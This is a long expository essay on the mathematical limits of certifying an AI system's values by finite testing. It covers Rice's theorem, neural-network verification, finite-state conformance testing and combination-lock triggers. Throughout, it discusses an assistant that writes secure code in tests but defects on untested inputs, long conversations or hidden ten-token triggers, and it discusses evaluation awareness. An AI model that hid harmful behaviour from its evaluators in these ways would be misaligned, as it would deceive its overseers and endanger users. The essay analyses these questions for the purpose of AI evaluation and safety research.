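# Formal limits on certifying an AI system's values through finite interaction

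## What would it mean to certify a system's values by testing it?

Companies that build AI systems test them before release, and many let outside evaluators test them too. Some of these tests measure skill, and the rest check how a system uses its skill, such as whether it follows its instructions when cheating would be easier or whether the code it writes is safe to run. Researchers call a system aligned if it acts according to human intentions or values, and a developer wants to know that a system is aligned before giving it serious work.

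An evaluator tests the system and decides what to conclude from the results. The evaluator can have only a finite interaction with the system, meaning a bounded number of exchanges, each of bounded length, but the conclusion usually covers situations that the test did not include. Computability theory, automata theory, statistics, learning theory, cryptography and game theory all contain theorems about such inferences. Some show that the inference fails, and others show that a short test is enough under the right assumptions. Which theorem matters depends on the conclusion, and "the tests show that the system has good values" can mean several different things, some much stronger than others.

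In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) describe a simple case. A company has built a capable, autonomous coding assistant and hopes to offer it to the public, use it on confidential government work, and have it help train future AI systems. The worry is that the assistant will write code with security holes, whether through incompetence, outside sabotage or goals it picked up in training. On each task, it either complies by writing secure code or defects by writing vulnerable code. The company runs it on 1,000 test tasks and deploys it only if it never defects. Customers would then use it 10,000 times. Suppose the assistant complies on all 1,000 tests.

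### Policies and access

Researchers who prove theorems about testing usually describe a system as a policy, the rule that gives its action, or its probabilities over actions, for every possible history of inputs. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the model's policy as its probability distribution over tokens given the preceding tokens. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, writes a history as an alternating list of the evaluator's inputs and the system's actions, and describes a test by the finite set of histories it can produce. The set of all histories is far larger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> different ten-token prompts.

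Two details of this definition limit what the perfect score shows. A policy gives probabilities, so running a task once yields one draw, and the same prompt may produce a secure program today and a vulnerable one tomorrow. The policy also describes the whole system as it runs, including its tools, filters and standing instructions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that enabling a new tool or swapping one safety filter for another can materially change the risk, so a test result applies to the deployed system only if the company deploys the configuration that was tested.

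Evaluators also differ in how much access they have. With black-box access, they see only the system's inputs and outputs. With white-box access, they can also see its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and internal activity, and can retrain it to look for dormant abilities. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares a black-box evaluator to someone judging software without reading or modifying its source code. The paper places grey-box access, such as seeing the model's output probabilities, between the two, and adds "outside-the-box" access to source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own findings.

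*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching evaluators' access to the decision at stake. Black-box testing might be enough for a minor update, grey-box for a significant jump in capability, and white-box when the decision to deploy depends on the result. The paper is about dangerous capabilities, not values, but limited access constrains tests of values in the same way. Limited time is also a constraint. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, had less than a week.

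In the theorems, what an evaluator lacks depends on their access to the system. A black-box evaluator lacks information about how the system behaves on untested inputs. In the theorems about programs, the evaluator is white-box and also has the code. That code is a complete description of the policy, but the evaluator may still have no workable method for determining from it whether the system has the values being certified.

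### Goals as reward functions

To describe goals mathematically, we also need a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and a reward function. The reward function assigns numerical scores to states or outcomes and represents what the agent pursues. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include whatever still matters about the past. For the coding assistant, the state would include the conversation so far and the contents of the customer's files.

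The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office and has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when its battery is low, go home to recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can. If its battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue it and fully recharge it, and it gets a reward of −3.

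The chapter leaves the other quantities open, so this example assumes that, on average, searching collects two cans and waiting collects half a can. Each search has an even chance of lowering the battery by one level, and a search that drains the battery completely collects nothing. In the long run, a robot that searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low earns 1.33 per step, while a robot that always searches earns 0.75. If rescues carry no penalty, the first robot still earns 1.33, but the second earns 1.5 because running out of battery now gets it recharged without a penalty.

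So the reward function determines which policy is best. But even in this example, different reward functions can have the same best policy. Recharging is best whether the rescue penalty is 1 or 300, so watching the robot wouldn't reveal which penalty it had.

### Certificates and evidence

People trust a sorting algorithm because a programmer can prove that it puts every admissible list in order, not because it has sorted many lists correctly. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) uses this example to separate proof from measurement. A proof yields a certificate, which is a verdict that must be right if its stated assumptions hold. Correctly sorted lists are evidence, which makes a verdict more likely to be right.

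Evidence can look overwhelming and still lean on one assumption. Kovařík and colleagues begin with what they call a naïve argument for the coding assistant. Give even odds that it is misaligned, and assume that a misaligned assistant would defect on any given task with a probability of 1%, independently each time. After 1,000 clean tests the odds of misalignment fall below 1 in 20,000. Change the 1% to one in 100,000 and the same perfect score moves the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 49.75%. Nothing in the test results says which figure to use. (The argument also assumes that the assistant behaves alike in tests and in use, which is why its inventors call it naïve.)

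A test is sound if it never passes a system that lacks the property being tested, and complete if it never fails a system that has it. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a test that fails every system is sound and one that passes every system is complete. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) relax both requirements by allowing limited rates of error. Their evaluator sets how often a misaligned system may pass and how often an aligned one may fail, then looks for the shortest test within those limits.

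Soundness and completeness always refer to a particular property, so the company's deployment rule can be complete for one property and not for another. The rule is complete for the property "writes secure code on every input", because an assistant with that property can fail the test only if the checkers raise a false alarm. It is not sound for that property, because an assistant that fails only on untested prompts also passes. For the laxer property "fails on fewer than one task in 10,000", the rule is no longer complete either if the company drew its tests at random, because an assistant that fails on one task in 20,000 has this property but would still fail the test about one time in twenty.

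### Four claims that a passed test might support

| Claim | For the coding assistant | What it would license |
|---|---|---|
| Record: the system behaved well on the tested inputs | All 1,000 test programs were secure | Publishing the score, comparing versions, moving on to harder tests |
| Forecast: it will behave well on inputs drawn like the tested ones | Few or none of the 10,000 uses will produce vulnerable code, if they resemble the tests | Release for the same kind of work, with a plan for the failures that remain |
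| Universal: it will behave well on every input | No prompt of any kind produces vulnerable code | Dropping security review of its code, even where users hunt for bad prompts |
| Goal: it pursues the right goals | It aims at what its developer and users want, secure code included | Handing it new tools and duties that nobody has tested or spelled out |

A perfect score directly supports only the record claim, and only if the checker is competent. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that can do harm in ways the evaluator cannot distinguish from compliance. For such an assistant, the record shows only that the company's checks found nothing. Careful auditors already word their conclusions this way. Brundage and colleagues propose four "assurance levels" that grade an auditor's confidence, and their sample conclusion for the lowest level reports what a three-week evaluation did not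 find.

The forecast claim depends on where the tasks came from. If the 1,000 tests are a random sample from the same source as the 10,000 uses, statistical inference can support the forecast. Often they are not, because evaluators have to rely on rules of thumb to find relevant inputs, as Casper and colleagues observe. The system must also behave the same way in tests and in use, which becomes doubtful if it has evaluation awareness, meaning it can detect signs of a test, and acts on those signs. A forecast also allows for some failures. An assistant that errs on one task in 5,000 has an 82% chance of a perfect score on the 1,000 tests, but would on average still write two vulnerable programs in 10,000 uses. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes the general point that rare failures add up to substantial risk when a system operates at large scale.

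One vulnerable program refutes the universal claim, but finding a thousand secure ones does not prove it. Most of the well-known impossibility results are about this claim. Großmann thinks general guarantees of alignment are out of reach, but stresses that these results are worst-case and do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

A vulnerable program does not refute the goal claim, because an assistant with excellent goals can make a mistake. Secure programs do not confirm it either, because an assistant with bad goals may not yet have had a reason to act on them. The goal claim also does not strictly imply the universal claim, since good goals guarantee good behaviour only in a system that is also competent. It still ranks as the strongest of the four because a developer who knew the assistant's goals could predict its conduct in work that nobody had thought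 to test.

The three uses the company hopes for therefore require different assurances. Members of the public will send prompts unlike any in the test set, some designed to cause trouble, and a forecast based on 1,000 ordinary tasks does not cover those. For confidential government work, the evaluator may have no tasks to sample. Helping to train future AI systems is the most demanding use. Testing for secure code covers only a small part of what could go wrong there, so the company would want to establish something close to the goal claim.

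A developer can also try to show that a system is safe without knowing its values. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes four kinds of safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe. In an inability case, the developer argues that the system could not cause severe harm even if it tried. In a supervision case, the developer argues that people or monitors would notice harmful outputs and step in. Neither depends on the goal claim. An incentives case does depend on it, because the developer argues from the training process that the system pursues the intended goal. An understanding case is meant to establish the universal claim. The developer would analyse the finished model well enough to certify that all its outputs are safe without checking every input. Shah and colleagues thought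 they were far from being able to make an understanding case.

### What "values" refers to

The word "values" is loose even when applied to people. Großmann, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, lists instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as different things a system might align with, and argues that the evaluator has to specify the target in advance. Otherwise almost any bad outcome can be called "unintended" afterwards, and a test can no longer detect misalignment. The coding example avoids this difficulty by choosing a narrow target.

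A machine's "values" can mean its disposition to act, which is its policy or some feature of that policy. Agarwal uses this sense and treats alignment as a semantic property, one that depends only on what a program computes and not on how it is written.

"Values" can also mean a reward function, as it does for Brown and colleagues. They count a robot as exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function. This definition judges the robot's behaviour by the human's standard and implies nothing about the robot's own goals. To connect behaviour to goals, they add the assumption that the robot chooses its actions to maximise some reward function of its own. For Santos-Grueiro, the hidden thing an evaluator wants to learn may be a reward function, an ordering of preferences or a set of rules.

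Finally, "values" can mean an internal representation, a pattern in the network's weights or activity that encodes a goal and steers behaviour. Two programs can have the same policy but different internal representations, so a black-box evaluator could not tell them apart even with unlimited time. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs, covers only semantic properties, so it applies to dispositions but not to internal representations.

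## Does Rice's theorem show that alignment cannot be verified?

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that could check every program, but not a proof that one particular program is safe. People often quote it as if it ruled out both.

Rice's theorem applies to semantic properties that are non-trivial, meaning that some programs have the property and others don't. Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can take the code of an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether the program has such a property. "Writes secure code on every prompt" is semantic and non-trivial, so the theorem covers it. The theorem already assumes an evaluator that can read all the code and has unlimited time and memory, so better access or more computing resources wouldn't help.

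The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a new program that takes any program's code, checks whether that program halts when given its own code, and does the opposite. Given its own code, the new program would halt if and only if it didn't halt, which is impossible.

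Now take any program Q with a fixed input, and a coding assistant that really is secure. Build a new assistant that handles each prompt like this:

1. Run Q for as many steps as the prompt has characters.
2. If Q has halted by then, write vulnerable code.
3. Otherwise, answer as the secure assistant would.

If Q never halts, the new assistant is secure on every prompt. If Q halts after five million steps, the new assistant writes vulnerable code on every prompt of at least five million characters, and on no others. An algorithm that could determine whether any given assistant is secure on every prompt could also determine whether any given Q halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

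A similar construction works for every non-trivial semantic property. If a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, then some other program B has it, and a program that first runs Q to the end and then behaves like B has the property exactly if Q halts. If the silent program has the property, the same construction with a B that lacks it gives a program that lacks the property exactly if Q halts.

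### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this construction to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They define a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and then calls a routine that harms people. The program does harm if and only if the machine halts, so no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm anyone. To extend this result to AI, they assume that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best human minds, must be able to simulate any Turing machine and has some harmful action available. They conclude that no algorithm can block all its harmful actions and allow the rest.

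Engineers verify some programs, such as those that schedule trains, by restricting what the programs can do. Alfonseca and colleagues don't think this helps with superintelligence. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs a general-purpose programming language and takes the state of the world as its input.

A few weeks later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which bases its argument on the difference between arbitrary and particular programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. In the same way, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. CSER adds that writing a program whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

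This is right about Rice's theorem, but particular programs can still be very hard to certify. Consider an assistant that writes vulnerable code only if the prompt contains a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. It is secure on every prompt, and its code might be only a page long, but nobody could have certified it before Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. Another assistant might write vulnerable code only if the prompt contains a valid derivation of a contradiction from the evaluator's axioms. If those axioms are consistent, this assistant is also secure, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the evaluator would need a stronger set of axioms to prove it.

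The reply about particular programs also leaves one part of the argument unanswered. A single assistant could run whatever program the user pastes in, wait for it to finish, and then write vulnerable code. No algorithm can predict, for every pasted program, whether vulnerable code will follow. This limits how well a system can be monitored one conversation at a time, which is how Großmann uses the result. The assistant as a whole can still be judged, because anyone can show that it is unsafe by pasting in a program that halts at once.

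CSER answers the monitoring problem better by pointing out that engineers can build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Even a time limit on pasted programs would be enough, since a monitor could run each one in isolation for that long and see whether it finishes.

### Systems built to be provable

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use Rice's theorem to argue for changing how people build AI. They assume that a judge already exists, meaning a function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. They show that no verifier can tell, for every AI model, whether the judge would accept all of the model's outputs. Their informal argument resembles Turing's. A model could contain a copy of the verifier, run it on its own code, and misbehave if the verdict is "aligned".

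Melo and colleagues emphasize that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs. A developer can instead start from components that provably have the desired property and combine them only by operations that preserve it, which yields infinitely many systems proven to have it. Compilers for statically typed languages already do this on a smaller scale. They accept only programs that they can show to be free of certain errors, and they reject some harmless programs as a result. Rice's theorem permits this because a compiler only has to be right about the programs it accepts.

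Their simplest design is a filter. The system computes an answer, the judge checks it, and if the judge rejects it, the system returns a fixed harmless answer instead. The combined system therefore always satisfies the judge, whatever the model inside is like. The hard part is now building the judge, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. This is especially hard in the coding example, because the judge has to decide whether a program it has never seen is secure, which is often a non-trivial semantic property of that program. The judge can still be sound if it rejects all code that it can't prove secure, but then it will also reject some secure code.

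The filter also requires the model to stop, since a judge can't assess an answer that never arrives. A language model on its own always stops if the developer caps the length of its answers. An agent that calls the model in a loop may not, so Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. Contrary to their claim, a guarantee of halting is not enough to make alignment decidable, which would require an algorithm that could settle it for every system of that kind. The assistant built from Q answers every prompt in finite time, but no algorithm can settle whether such assistants are secure. Their example is decidable because its inputs also have a fixed size. If each input is L bits long, an evaluator can try all 2<sup>L</sup> of them.

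Even without a limit on the input, the evaluator can search for a violation by trying all the one-character prompts, then all the two-character prompts, and so on, running many in parallel so that one endless computation doesn't hold up the rest. This search will eventually find a prompt that leads to vulnerable code, if one exists and the evaluator can recognise vulnerable code. If no such prompt exists, the search runs forever, and the failure to find one never proves that there are none.

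### Checking finite networks

A deployed language model can take in only a limited amount of text (its context) at once, and it does arithmetic with a fixed number of digits. It therefore computes a finite function from contexts to probabilities over the next token. Any question about that function that a computer can check input by input is decidable, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply. But checking every input is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens, the number of full contexts has about 470,000 digits. An agent that saves files and reads them back has even more possible states, though still finitely many.

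A network can be checked without trying every input, and the best-known result on the limits of such methods concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, which is the function max(0, x). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a network has an input in a given range whose output falls in a given forbidden range.

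A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is the offending input, and the check is to run the network on it. A problem is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. To show this, Katz and colleagues translated a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute "not c" as 1 − c, and it can compute a whole clause with a single ReLU:

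y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>2</sub> + q<sub>3</sub>))

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its three terms is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the sum can reach n only if some input satisfies the formula. A few extra ReLUs extend the proof to inputs that can take any value between 0 and 1. So a fast method for checking all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

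Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a violation exists. Certifying that none exists is the complementary problem, which is in the class coNP. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete, and presents this as one of five "pillars of impossibility" for safe, highly capable AI. But completeness is about the hardest cases in an infinite family. It implies that any method will be slow on some networks, unless P = NP (meaning every problem in NP has a fast solution), and it doesn't establish whether a given network is one of them. Someone who wants reliably hard instances has to design them, as cryptographers do.

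Katz and colleagues went on to check 45 prototype networks that advise drone aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. Every ReLU is either active or at zero, so a naive check might have to go through 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. Their solver avoided most of this by considering both cases for a ReLU only when it had to. It proved, for example, that the networks always report no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. It ran out of time on one property and found a real violation of another.

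Larger regions take much longer to verify. Proving that changes to one particular input could not alter the advice took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. Checking consistency across all inputs at once was feasible only for small networks.

Researchers compare such tools in a yearly contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 contest had thirteen tools, and α,β-CROWN won. It computes upper and lower bounds on what each layer can output for a whole region of inputs. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 tasks in the main track,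 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples.

The largest network in the 2026 contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the tasks were to determine whether changing anywhere from one to all of an image's pixels could alter its classification. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The team that proposed the vision transformer benchmark shrank its networks to at most 76,000 parameters and three layers to make verification possible. The contest's other vision transformers were larger but took only four or five numbers as input. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters.

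Some small networks are still hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 tasks on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. The winning tool failed to settle 2,994 of the tasks within 1,000 seconds each, including 14% of those for one network. Another network classified 84% of test images correctly, but the tool could certify for only 66% that tiny changes would not affect the correct answer.

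Most of these tasks are also local, covering a small region around one input. The contest includes some networks that a tool must check over an entire bounded space of states, but these have between two and six input dimensions and a few thousand parameters. In the task closest to language processing, a language model turns sentences into lists of numbers, and the tools verify only a tiny classifier that recognises, for instance, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. In every task, somebody has written the property in a formal language, which nobody has done for "pursues the right goals".

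A certificate from such a tool is also only as reliable as the tool. The organisers counted 94 results from the fourth-placed program as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. Many verification methods assume exact real arithmetic, but the network they certify will run with rounding.

The worst case is harder for transformers in general than for ReLU networks, and how hard it is depends on details of the model. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) considers an idealised transformer that reads texts of any length but attends to exactly one earlier or later position at a time. Deciding whether two such transformers compute the same thing is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that a checker may need memory that grows exponentially with their size. The problem is still decidable, even though there are infinitely many possible texts. For more realistic kinds of attention, it becomes undecidable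 if the numerical precision is finite but can grow without limit. Fixing the precision, as every real system does, makes the problem decidable, but it remains at least as hard as any problem a nondeterministic algorithm can solve in exponential time.

### All finite machines, and machines that change

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that restricting AI to finite machines doesn't solve the problem. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. A structure is a set of objects with relations between them, such as cities joined by roads. A first-order sentence makes a claim about the objects in a structure, using words like "every", "some", "and" and "not".

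This proof also relies on the halting problem. The complete record of a computation that halts is a finite grid, with one row for each step and one column for each memory cell used. For any Turing machine, a logician can write a sentence that is true only in structures that contain a complete record of that machine running from its starting position to a halt. If the machine halts, the sentence is true in some finite structure. If it never halts, the sentence is false in every finite structure, so its negation is true in all of them. An algorithm that could recognise which sentences hold in all finite structures could therefore determine whether any given machine halts.

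Every structure in the theorem is finite, and the undecidability arises because there is no limit on their size. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a computer can certify any single fixed structure by exhaustive search, though the search may be infeasible. The impossibility concerns a certificate that covers every possible finite hardware configuration, which a company deploying one model on known hardware doesn't need. Even if the company wants a guarantee for machines of every size, Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't rule out proving a particular sentence, just as a programmer can prove that a sorting algorithm works on lists of every length.

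Gumbau Mezquita replies that an AI which rewrites itself may turn into a different configuration, so a certificate for the present one will not last. The paper represents self-modification as a rule that takes a program and returns its successor. It then applies Rice's theorem again to prove that, for certain rules, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its successor has the same safety status. The proof covers only rules that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, which excludes a rule that adopts a new version only if it comes with a valid proof of safety.

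The paper concludes from this theorem that a system can be certified for lasting safety only if it has stopped changing its behaviour, but this doesn't follow. For example, a secure assistant could rewrite itself every day to add a higher version number to its answers. It would compute a new function each day, and a short proof could show that every version is safe.

### Agarwal's trilemma

*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) combines several of these obstacles into one result. It lists three properties that a verification procedure should have: soundness, generality and tractability. A general procedure is complete, and its verdict holds for all possible inputs. A tractable one finishes in time polynomial in the size of the system. Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three.

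The paper gives an example for each pair. A solver that works through every case of a ReLU network is sound and general but slow. A solver restricted to a bounded range of inputs is sound and tractable but doesn't cover the rest. A learned score like those developers use in training applies to every system and is quick to compute, but a misaligned system can pass.

These examples don't quite work. Katz and colleagues proved their hardness result for inputs between 0 and 1, so bounding the inputs doesn't make verification fast. A learned score can reject aligned systems, in which case it isn't general by the paper's definition. The last two pairs are still trivially achievable, since a procedure that rejects every system is sound and fast, and one that accepts every system is general and fast. The slow but sound and general solver exists for ReLU networks but, by Rice's theorem, not for systems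 as powerful as a Turing machine.

A more serious problem is that the trilemma's premises contradict each other. The conditions listed for its main theorem require alignment to be a semantic property, which means that two networks that compute the same function must be equally aligned. They also require that some two networks compute the same function but differ in alignment. No property can meet both requirements.

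Rice's theorem applies to alignment only if alignment is a semantic property, but the argument that a sound and tractable procedure can't be general assumes that it isn't. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes a network's internal activity but not its outputs. Agarwal says that a sound verifier has to give both versions the same verdict, because a certificate is about what the system computes. If one version is aligned and the other isn't, the verdict must be wrong for one of them. But if a certificate is about what the system computes, it is hard to see how relabelling neurons could make an aligned system misaligned.

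Most of the evidence that two networks could behave alike but have different goals concerns networks that behave alike only on inputs like those in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained agents on levels that always had a coin at the far end. The agents learned to run to the end and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Such an agent behaves like a coin-seeking agent on the training levels but differently on others, so the two compute different functions. Two networks that agree on every input, including inputs unlike anything in training, can't differ in this way.

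An evaluator might still care about internal differences between two networks that compute the same function, for example because further training can change them in different ways. "Aligned" then refers to an internal representation, and Rice's theorem no longer applies.

Agarwal's remaining claim is that a general and tractable procedure can't be sound, because a fast procedure can examine only finitely many inputs, and two systems can agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. This is correct for an evaluator with only black-box access. An evaluator with white-box access can prove things about untested inputs, as α,β-CROWN does when it computes bounds for a whole region of inputs.

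The trilemma's conclusion still holds for ReLU networks, because it requires only one of the three arguments. The NP-completeness proof of Katz and colleagues implies that, if P ≠ NP, no sound and general procedure can be fast, so no procedure has all three properties. An evaluator who wants a fast and sound procedure therefore has to accept that it will sometimes fail to certify a network that deserves it. Bound computations that don't split into cases already work like this. They run quickly, but they return no verdict when the bounds are too loose to show that a network is safe.

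## When can a finite set of tests settle how a system always behaves?

An evaluator with only black-box access has to infer the answers a system would give from the answers it has already given. Edward Moore proved in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956) that no finite experiment is enough for this unless the evaluator already knows something about the system.

Moore's theorem is about finite-state machines, which have a finite number of internal states. The input and the current state determine the machine's output and its next state. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use a turnstile as an example. Suppose it has two states, locked and unlocked, and starts locked. A coin unlocks it. Pushing the bar then lets one person through and locks it again. When the turnstile is locked, the bar doesn't move.

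Moore showed that for any finite experiment on any machine, some other machine would have given the same outputs but behaves differently later. If the longest test of the turnstile has 1,000 inputs, an engineer can build a second turnstile that passes every test but counts its inputs and lets everyone through free from the 1,001st onwards. A coding assistant could likewise write secure code until a conversation runs longer than any the evaluator tried.

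Each test still rules out every machine that would have answered differently, but more than one machine always remains possible.

### What a limit on the number of states buys

The faulty turnstile needs about 1,000 states to count to 1,000, so an evaluator who somehow knew that the turnstile being tested had at most 50 states could rule out this fault.

In general, if the specification has n states and the real machine has at most m, any difference in their behavior shows up on some sequence of at most n + m − 1 inputs. To see why, suppose we pool the states of both machines and group those that respond alike to every single input. We then regroup them by their responses to every sequence of two inputs, then three, and so on. Once a round splits no group, no later round will. A pool of n + m states allows at most n + m − 1 rounds of splitting.

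So a finite test is enough, but a crude one is very long. If the specification has two states and the system has at most 50, the evaluator would have to try about two quadrillion sequences, covering every possible series of 51 inputs, each a coin or a push.

M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 independently found a shorter set of tests, which engineers call the W-method. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, explains why it isn't enough to try every transition once. Suppose a turnstile fails to lock again after someone goes through. A coin followed by a push produces the right output, and the fault appears only if the tester pushes a second time. The tester has to check which state the machine ended up in, and can do so only by giving it more inputs. The method goes like this:

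1. Estimate m, the largest number of states the unknown machine might have.
2. For each state of the known machine, find a sequence of inputs that leads to it from the start. Extend each of these sequences by every possible single input, so that together they cover every transition.
3. Find a set W of sequences that tells the known machine's states apart, meaning that any two states respond differently to at least one of them.
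4. Run every sequence from step 2, followed by every possible sequence of up to m − n further inputs, followed by every sequence in W. Reset the machine before each test.

For the turnstile, W needs only a single push, since a locked bar stays put and an unlocked one moves. If the real turnstile has at most two states, three tests are enough to establish how it always behaves: push-push, coin-coin-push and coin-push-push. A machine that passes them must have exactly two states, which respond differently to a push. Each push therefore shows which state the machine was in, and the tests together confirm all four transitions.

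If the machine may have extra states, two states could respond identically to W and still differ on later inputs. The arbitrary inputs in the middle of each test are there to reveal such differences. Chow proved that each additional input allowed there distinguishes at least one more state, until all m are distinguished from one another.

Chow tried the method by hand on three designs. In each case the correct design served as the unknown machine, and Chow assumed that it had as many states as the design on paper. A graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 tests, averaging four inputs each, and they exposed eight errors. Trying every sequence of 13 inputs would have taken about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> tests. In a process-control system, 48 tests found an error that testing every transition, or even every pair of consecutive transitions, could have missed.

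The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states the evaluator allows for. With e extra states, the turnstile needs 3 × 2<sup>e</sup> tests, which is 3,072 for ten extra states and 3.2 billion for thirty. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (Larrauri and Bloem, 2022) states that the number of tests for a machine with d possible inputs grows in proportion to n<sup>2</sup>d<sup>e+1</sup>, and that the exponential factor is unavoidable. Later methods often produce smaller test suites in practice, but the W-method is optimal in the worst case.

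The method also assumes a reliable reset and a machine that doesn't change during the test. Starting a new conversation resets a plain language model, but an agent that keeps files between sessions needs those files restored too. If a model samples its words at random, the evaluator has to repeat the tests and can draw only probabilistic conclusions.

The method's guarantee depends on the estimate in step 1, which Chow left to human judgment. Vaandrager and Melse think it is unrealistic to assume that a black box has only a few extra states, because each yes-or-no variable added to a program can double the number of states. Ten such variables could turn the two-state turnstile into a machine with 2,048 states, and the W-method would then need more than 10<sup>616</sup> tests.

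Another proposed assumption is that every state of the real machine lies within k inputs of some familiar situation. For the turnstile, the familiar situations are the start and the moment after a coin. With k = 10, this assumption allows machines with up to 3,071 states, and the 3,072 tests designed for ten extra states catch every fault in them. This is an improvement, but the number of tests still grows exponentially in k. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) extends the W-method to a more general kind of automaton, and its guarantee also holds only for machines in an assumed class.

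### The combination lock

Moore used combination locks to show that some machines can't be identified quickly by any method. A padlock with ten digits and a four-digit combination has five states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far. A wrong digit sends it back to the start, and it opens only in the last state. Yannakakis (2006) notes in a lecture on testing that with d possible inputs and n states, an experimenter has to try all d<sup>n−1</sup> combinations, which is 10,000 here. This is true even if the experimenter knows everything about the design except the combination. If the device might be a dummy that never opens, then after 9,999 failures only the last attempt can show whether it is a working lock.

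An assistant that writes vulnerable code only after one particular string of ten tokens is a lock of the same kind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has 11 states and 50,000<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>47</sup>, combinations. At a billion prompts a second, trying them all would take about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> years. So a small limit on the number of states does little to make exhaustive testing practical if each state accepts many inputs.

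In a language model, this kind of fault may not need any extra states. The model's state includes the text in its context, so it already records which tokens the model has received. A trigger, meaning an input on which the system departs from its usual behaviour, only changes the output. Chow calls a fault in the output an operation error. It is the easiest kind to catch in a small machine, because the tester only has to try every transition once, but a language model has far too many transitions to try.

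### Learning the machine

The W-method starts from a specification. An evaluator without one could try to work out the machine from its behaviour, which is the problem Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) solves. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries* (Worrell, 2017) describes L* in terms of a learner who can put two kinds of question to a teacher. In a membership query, which is an ordinary test, the learner might ask whether the padlock is open after a given sequence of digits. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine, and the teacher either confirms that it is right or supplies a sequence on which it is wrong.

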